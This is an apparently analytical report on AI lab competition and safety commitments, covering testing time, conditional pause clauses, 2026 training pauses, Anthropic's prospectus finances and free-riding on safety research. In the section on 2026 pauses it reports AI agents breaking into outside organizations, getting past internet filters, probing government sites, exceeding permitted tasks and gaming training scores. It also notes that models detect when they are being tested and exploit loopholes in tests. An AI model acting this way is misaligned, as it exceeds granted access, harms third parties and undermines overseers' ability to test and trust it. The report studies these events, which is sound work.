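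The table does not separate safety from other research, so it does not show how much DeepMind spent on safety. DeepMind's expenses grew 3.75-fold between 2017 and 2021, so safety spending would have nearly doubled even if its share of expenses had halved.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team did keep growing after competition arrived. In August 2024 Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who worked on safety at the lab, wrote that the team had grown by 39 percent the year before and by 37 percent so far that year. These increases nearly doubled the team in less than two years. The team started small, and the lab's other teams may have grown faster. Even so, the increases are evidence against the simple prediction that a lab under competitive pressure cuts safety research first.

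DeepMind's new publication rules may have affected safety research more than any change in the budget. One employee told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile move against OpenAI. A person close to the company said it does not block papers on security weaknesses and regularly publishes them. If the employee was right, Google funded safety research and then withheld the findings from some of the people who could have used them.

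## Has competition already shortened testing and weakened safety commitments?

Google's safety team kept growing after ChatGPT arrived, even as the company became more secretive. Other labs show clearer signs of retreat. Between 2023 and mid-2026, OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power and then disbanded it, and reportedly cut its testing time from months to days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises to hold back dangerous models. Rivalry between labs grew over the same period, but research also sped up, and new managers and laws affected what the labs did.

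### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

This wording was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips to do 100 units of work a year. The promise could mean 20 units a year, 5 units a year, or very little until the fourth year. A person familiar with the team described all three readings to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and said OpenAI never told the team which one it meant. The promise also covered only the chips secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later quadrupled, 20 units would be 5 percent of the new total.

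Six people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent under any interpretation of the promise, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after creating it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike that they would concentrate on rigorous testing of models in development. The promise had allowed for work by other teams, so the refused requests do not show how much computing power OpenAI devoted to the problem in total.

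The shortage began during GPT-4's long stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. Most of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the person best able to argue for its share of chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not keep the promise even though it was ahead. It may have wanted the chips to extend its lead, but an internal power struggle explains at least part of the shortage.

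### From months of testing to days

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

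OpenAI gave its own account of faster releases that month in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it handles the most dangerous capabilities. It said new training methods let it produce better models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. If the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of managers, asks for more evidence, OpenAI also runs slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

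Automation could make a few days of testing as informative as weeks of older testing, but only for things a computer can score. To find out whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, researchers have to watch people attempt related tasks with and without it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, none of the nine companies it assessed ran such a trial on its current flagship model. Testing has also become harder, which is a reason to spend longer on it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognize when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests.

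Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. The companies may have done the tests on time, but outsiders could not check them before customers began using the models.

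Labs also use their models internally before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after employees had been using the model widely for some time. It was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use.

### Two clauses about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor behaves recklessly. The clause covers models with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

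Ten months later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) linked delays to the company's position in the AI race. The link applies to "highly capable" models, which could replace or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams. Anthropic currently counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
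|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A competitor may "develop or release a system with High or Critical capability" and do so "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". OpenAI must "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". |
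| Response | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". | Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed". |
| Limit | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must announce it and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". | The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". |

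Under its clause, OpenAI may be less careful if a competitor is careless, while Anthropic promises in its clause to be more careful if it is well ahead.

OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unprotected model would raise the risk to the public and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. A criminal who can get help from that model doesn't need to get past OpenAI's protections. The three limits stop OpenAI from matching the competitor completely. But if every lab adopted the same clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab.

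Competitors can also affect OpenAI's safeguards even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's protections are sufficient. The three limits don't apply to that judgment, so OpenAI could accept weaker protections without announcing that it had lowered its standard. Senior managers can also reject the group's advice.

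### What Anthropic stopped promising

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic had previously committed to pause developing and releasing a model if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether such promises had ever been unconditional. One noted that an earlier text describing them did not explicitly mention a lab pausing on its own, but thought it would be strange to read it as meaning that a lab would pause only if others did.

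Under its new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In that second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good. It does not promise to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. Leads have been so short that Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

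Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause under the policy (Anthropic, 2026), and several labs withheld models or paused work that year. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. The July 2026 version of the policy still had an appendix on competitors.

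The company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint does little good unless others do the same. It argued that if a careful lab stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

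But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected a race, much as the small-town banks changed their lending before any new competitor arrived. No rival had forced it to choose between its promise and its place at the frontier, so the company's own reasoning is the main evidence that competition caused the change.

### Comparing labs under different pressure

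If competition were the main cause of shorter testing and weaker safety commitments, labs that depend most on their next model should release models faster and take fewer precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on investors' money and AI sales, while Google DeepMind can draw on Google's advertising profits. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus, then its largest model, between May 2025 and February 2026, about three months apart. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two successors by mid-December. Google released Gemini 3 Pro about eight months after it first released Gemini 2.5 Pro. These intervals fit the prediction about release speed, though companies choose their own version numbers, and Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in between.

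The safety grades fit it less well. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using public documents and questionnaire answers. The evidence runs to June 3, 2026. The table gives the overall scores, on a scale where an A is 4, and the grades in the two areas closest to testing and commitments.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
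|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud belong to groups with large profits from advertising or online shopping. Their average score is 1.40, compared with 1.21 for the other six companies, a small difference for such a rough measure. The two companies with the highest scores, Anthropic and OpenAI, have no such profits. Frequent releases don't go with low scores either, since Anthropic released often and had the highest score.

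Commoditization better fits the scores at the bottom of the table. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all release open-weight models, which other companies can host and sell, and their scores average 0.64, compared with 2.32 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But these four companies are also further from the frontier, so they may see less need to prepare for extreme risks. Three are Chinese and work under a different system of rules, and they publish less about their internal rules. Four of the five companies with the lowest scores did not answer the questionnaire. A company that did careful work in private would get a poor grade, and the panel could not verify what the others claimed.

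Changes in the grades are also hard to interpret. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, xAI's fell from D to F and Meta's rose from D to D+, but the Future of Life Institute also added measures of serious incidents and military use, and a new member joined the panel. The institute takes a position on competition too. In a summary of the index, it describes its aim as counteracting competitive pressures that may reward profits over safety.

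### Was competition the cause?

The case that competition has weakened safety commitments is strongest for promises to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their commitments depend on what competitors do, and both gave competition as the reason. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. But a company that finds a promise inconvenient has an obvious reason to blame its rivals, since that sounds better than saying the promise was too burdensome to keep.

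The evidence on testing time is weaker. Testing got shorter as the leading labs drew closer together, which fits the race models, but training methods changed over the same years. If a lab can improve a model every few weeks with modest extra training, it will release more often and test each version for less time even without a rival. Competition may still be why OpenAI responded to those methods by shortening tests instead of releasing fewer models.

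OpenAI's management is the main alternative to competition as an explanation for the superalignment case. Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, quotes Altman as saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". Anthropic faced the same rivals as OpenAI but received better grades for its safety framework and governance. In early 2026 it also refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract, so it kept at least one commitment that cost it money.

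Some commitments changed for reasons that have little to do with competition. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its evaluations from three months to six, after missing one deadline by three days. It said the shorter interval forced staff to rush. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its stricter security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to plan a theft. Anthropic called the revision minor. It came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The release may have influenced the timing, but that is not evidence of pressure from a particular rival.

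Politics also affected what each lab could promise. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the labs' poor grades in December 2025 on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. On this account, competition weakens safety and governments allow it to. Laws have since required more of the labs, and OpenAI published a separate framework to show how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Written policies were becoming more common, but their promises to pause were becoming weaker.

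Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave the public exposed to harm. Their point is about the risks of AI, but the same difficulty applies to the effects of competition. A direct study would compare how long each lab tested each model with how close its nearest rival was at the time, but labs do not routinely publish how long they test.

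## Which labs held back in 2026, and what let them do it?

By mid-2026 the main labs had weakened their written promises to pause, yet several of them held models back or stopped training that year. Anthropic limited access to its most capable model for about four months and later postponed training a new one. OpenAI stopped training after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) reached systems they were supposed to leave alone. Holding back cost these labs money, and Anthropic's prospectus contains enough figures to estimate how much it cost Anthropic.

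### The main cases

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model practises tasks by trial and error and receives a score.

| Lab and step | Date and length | Trigger | What continued | Cost and competitive position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos | February to June, about four months | Risk of misuse | Sales of other Claude models | Gave up a large part of a lead of several months, by its own account |
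| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Announced 18 August; two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September | Joint first in early September |
| Anthropic pauses risky training tasks and outside hacking tests | Announced 31 August; several weeks | Its models broke into three organizations during tests | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Joint first in early September |
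| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Announced by 25 September; until it has better safeguards | Agents got past internet limits | Work on less capable models | Behind Anthropic's newest model |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September; open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Lost a release planned for October |
| Google restricts access to Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, at launch | Unclear | Four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November | Catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic |
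| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | Announced 30 November; at least six weeks, to January | A stricter safety standard, with no incident | Smaller research projects and sales | "Very substantial", by its own account; rivals a few months away at most |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in its own research | Announced 30 November; 14 days for each model, as a trial | Fear that AI will improve itself too fast for people to check | Safety and security research | As above |

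OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the August dates. The reason for its September pause is less clear. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports the internal test results, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that company's summer pause.

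The rankings come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in early September, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed both later that month.

Google's case is the weakest evidence of restraint. 9to5Google reported the restricted launch in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), but a company may also release a model in stages because it is short of chips. Google claimed that Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its four autumn releases, ranked first among coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

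The Mythos case involved the largest sacrifice of a lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. He made that estimate months later while defending the company's record, and outsiders cannot check how long the lead would otherwise have lasted.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

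In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt to AI development but announced that Anthropic would slow down to better protect its next model's weights (the parameters that make it work) from theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause in pretraining could therefore use up much of a typical lead over an American rival.

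Anthropic also moved staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. More than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following them. The company had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters make theft harder, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether safety research received more computing power.

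UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay, that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic could extend the delay in January. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November. It then paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, as Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

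The 14-day wait applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that safety and security researchers may use the model once the company confirms it is safe to run internally. The aim is to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

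In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks that figure is slightly low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's worked example. He also estimated that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 14-day wait would therefore gain more time than the longer pretraining delay, provided that Anthropic makes the trial permanent.

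It is hard to verify that the delay happened. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but believes some work was delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

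### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. The third-quarter figures below come from press reports because the accounts in the filing end in June.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the first, second and third quarters of 2026 | $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion |
| Operating loss in 2024 and 2025 | $2.98 billion and $8.06 billion |
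| Operating result in the first half of 2026 | Loss of $0.69 billion, with a profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter |
| Computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Cash and readily available investments at the end of June | About $132 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing power | At least $417 billion, or up to $807 billion with cancellable and planned contracts |
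| Share of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old | More than 80% |

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the annual losses, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives the quarterly revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports the cash and the larger commitments total, which the New York Times tallied. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives the smaller total.

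Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure is a poor guide to what it could afford. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, mainly because investors' convertible notes (loans they can swap for shares) rose in value along with the company. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over those six months.

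Later profits are less certain. Mowshowitz cites Bloomberg's figure of an 11 percent adjusted operating margin for the third quarter, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion before some costs are counted. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, thought the company might instead make a small loss that quarter because of payments to its foundation.

Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not accept similar limits. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because omitting one can lead to lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. Market figures in Yeni Şafak are more informative. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic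 received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers had moved much of their routine work to cheap models while continuing to pay Anthropic for the rest. Even so, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

### How much delay could Anthropic afford?

The Mythos case suggests that holding back one model need not hurt sales much. Anthropic withheld Mythos for most of the second quarter, yet its revenue more than doubled that quarter and it made its first operating profit. The chip shortage probably hid some of the cost, since Anthropic could sell all its spare capacity without Mythos.

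The third-quarter figures give a rough idea of what a six-week gap in releases could cost. If 80 percent of the $16.8 billion came from models less than six months old, those models earned about $6.2 billion in six weeks. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. It is not known how much of that income would disappear if the next model came six weeks late.

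| Share of newer models' sales lost for six weeks | Revenue lost | Profit lost | Share of $132 billion in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.3% |
| 25% | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.8% |
| 100% | $6.2 billion | $4.1 billion | 3.1% |

The last row is an extreme case, because most customers would keep using their current Claude model if its successor were late. The 80 percent figure measures how quickly customers upgrade, not how many would leave. Even so, the loss in that row would equal more than two quarters of adjusted operating profit but only about 3 percent of the company's cash. A manager who watched quarterly profits would therefore see a serious cost that one who watched the bank balance would barely notice.

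Anthropic could also have survived a much longer delay at its mid-2026 spending level. Its operating costs in the second quarter were about $10.6 billion, so $132 billion would have covered them for about three years with no revenue.

But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the chips. That is $36 billion more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, $67 billion, even before it pays its employees. Its cash would cover that gap for less than four years, or less than two if customers cut their spending by half. These figures are pessimistic because the chips will arrive gradually and Anthropic can cancel some contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch note that it can end one deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. The stock market listing also raised about $81 billion, though Anthropic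 may not have received all of it because the prospectus provided for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares.

Cash covers a lab's expenses while it waits, but a moat determines whether its customers are still there afterwards. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but the strength of its moat is uncertain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that usage-based revenue made up 83 percent of the first-half total and that, by the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation, monthly revenue growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

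The contracts also give Anthropic a reason to hurry that a lab with less money would not have. It ordered computing power expecting its revenue to keep growing quickly, and that revenue depends heavily on new models. A single six-week delay hardly matters when the commitments run for a decade or more, but repeatedly falling behind would matter.

### What is known about OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing and postponed its share sale until 2027, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation for it. Its revenue seems similar to Anthropic's. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion, compared with $67 billion a year for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. The two measures may not count the same things.

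OpenAI was also raising money while it held back. Bloomberg reported at the end of September, the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A lab that needs investors has a reason to avoid a long delay, and also a reason to avoid another break-in. The figures do not show which mattered more to OpenAI, but they do rule out the idea that only a lab with no need for outside money can hold back.

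### Did a moat explain the restraint?

Anthropic's lead best explains the limits on Mythos. The company was several months ahead and gave up part of that lead, much as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a leader whose follower is some way behind. But a lead of several months is not durable, and Anthropic had a weaker summer once Mythos was out. Mowshowitz attributes that summer to unpopular Claude models, customers' concerns about data retention and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the earlier wait hurt the company.

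A lead explains the November delay less well, since Amodei described the American labs as close together. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested two reasons why Anthropic could delay without losing much ground. Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder for Chinese companies to distil their models, so those companies were falling behind, and safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. The second reason fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows down too. But Google was releasing models throughout the autumn, and Anthropic still delayed its training.

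Google's conduct is the clearest evidence that money was not the main cause of restraint. Alphabet's profits gave Google the greatest capacity to wait. It had also had its own incident. KTVU reports that in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Google restricted one model at launch and kept going with the rest. It had an incentive to catch up, and Alphabet's money made that easier.

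Incidents explain the pauses in August and September much better than market leads do. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training within weeks of discovering that their agents had broken into other organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies blamed the tasks they used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model kept assuming it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, concluded that OpenAI's agents had been trying to raise their scores. The pauses were partly a way to fix the product, because if the training tasks taught agents to ignore limits, continuing the same training would have produced more agents that no business could safely use. This is the incentive in Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents. A lab can act on it without a durable market lead,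 as long as it has enough money to stop for a few weeks.

Employees added pressure, though it is hard to measure. In July, staff from several rival labs signed a joint statement about the pace of AI development. They called on Washington to support international work on tools for slowing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Researchers' concerns had a more direct effect at OpenAI, where they contributed to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei argues that recruitment has a similar influence. He says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in it once candidates told them so. If he is right, restraint can help a lab recruit scarce researchers even if the lab isn't ahead.

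No American law required any of these steps, and President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down. Governments were still an audience for them. OpenAI's agents had probed official websites, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay and waiting period as a demonstration of rules he wanted Congress to adopt for every lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, but points out that at other times it does not, or is forced to by circumstances. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a choice was forced.

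Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced the delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Shareholders could not easily have overruled the company, because its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The reaction to a six-week delay does not show how investors or customers would treat a longer one. Each lab in the table kept selling models close to the best available while it held back, so none of them learned how long customers would wait for a lab that had fallen behind.

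## Do followers free-ride on the leaders' safety work?

A firm free-rides when it benefits from something another firm paid for. A follower can copy a leader's published safety methods and its models' capabilities, and it can gain time while the leader holds back. Copying a safety method makes the follower's own models safer, but copying a capability can spread the danger the leader was trying to contain. None of the labs that held back in 2026 could make its competitors wait too. While Anthropic limited access to Mythos, other developers kept training, and by late August one of them had published a model with similar hacking skills.

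### Why labs underpay for safety research

A published safety method is a public good, because any number of labs can use it and the lab that developed it cannot charge them. Each lab therefore has a reason to let another pay for the research, since the lab that pays bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit.

Suppose four labs each have a franchise value of $100 billion. A new method of monitoring AI agents would cost $100 million to develop and would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points at any lab that used it. If a disaster destroyed the whole franchise, the method would save each lab $50 million on average. No lab would develop it alone, although the four together would save $200 million.

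If a disaster at one lab also cost each of the others half its franchise, a lab that gave the method to its three rivals would protect itself against their accidents too. That protection would be worth another 3 × 0.05% × $50 billion, or $75 million. The lab's total benefit would then be $125 million, so the research would pay for itself, but only if the lab shared the method.

The lab's gain is only $25 million, and it would disappear if the method helped rivals take customers worth more than that. Each lab would still prefer that another lab pay. The rivals might also use the extra safety to go faster, as labs do in Gan's race model, which would cancel part of the benefit.

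### Two practices that followers copied

In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Two years later, in the technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek reported that it had used a version of the method, with the model's own judgments as feedback, and that people's ratings of the model's answers had improved. DeepSeek used a method designed to make models harmless to improve its product, much as other companies did with the 2017 work on human preferences.

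Staged release spread faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners examined the model during those two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have a stricter, more permanent arrangement that requires organizations to register to use their most capable hacking models.

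By November other Chinese developers were holding back too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship model private. But China's commerce ministry had proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, so the developers may have been responding to their government more than copying Anthropic. Alibaba also has commercial reasons to keep its weights private.

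### What labs share and what they keep

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. One lab's silence on these subjects could hurt the others, because a new way to trick its models into helping criminals may also work on its competitors' models.

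Labs withhold what would help a rival catch up, including weights, training data and most training methods. They have a better reason to keep some safety work private, because a detailed description of a filter would help people evade it. Anthropic has described its defences against copying in general terms and sent the technical details only to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab is withholding safety work to prevent misuse or to protect its lead, as in the dispute over whether DeepMind blocked a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities.

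None of the Forum's six members was a Chinese developer, so the companies most often accused of free-riding were outside the agreement. They have also published little safety work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, states that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

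### How capability travels without its safeguards

A lab protects a model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests. It also uses filters, account checks and staff who look for misuse. When another developer distils the model, it trains its own model on the original's answers. This transfers skills but not the filters, account checks or staff, and it transfers refusals only if the developer includes them in its training.

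Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original safeguards, but it gave no measurements. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a small independent test by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, expecting it to inherit some of DeepSeek's political censorship. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that there was. Censorship is different from a safeguard against weapons, and CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits from showing that they don't inherit censorship. Still, the result shows that a model's restrictions don't always pass to a copy.

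Open-weight models lose their protection more directly, because anyone who downloads one can alter its trained refusals and run it without the developer's filters or staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, noted in 2026 that users can get around the safeguards on any open-weight model they host themselves. Tests that only try to trick such a model with clever wording therefore understate how easily a determined person could misuse it.

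### Anthropic's accusation and the replies

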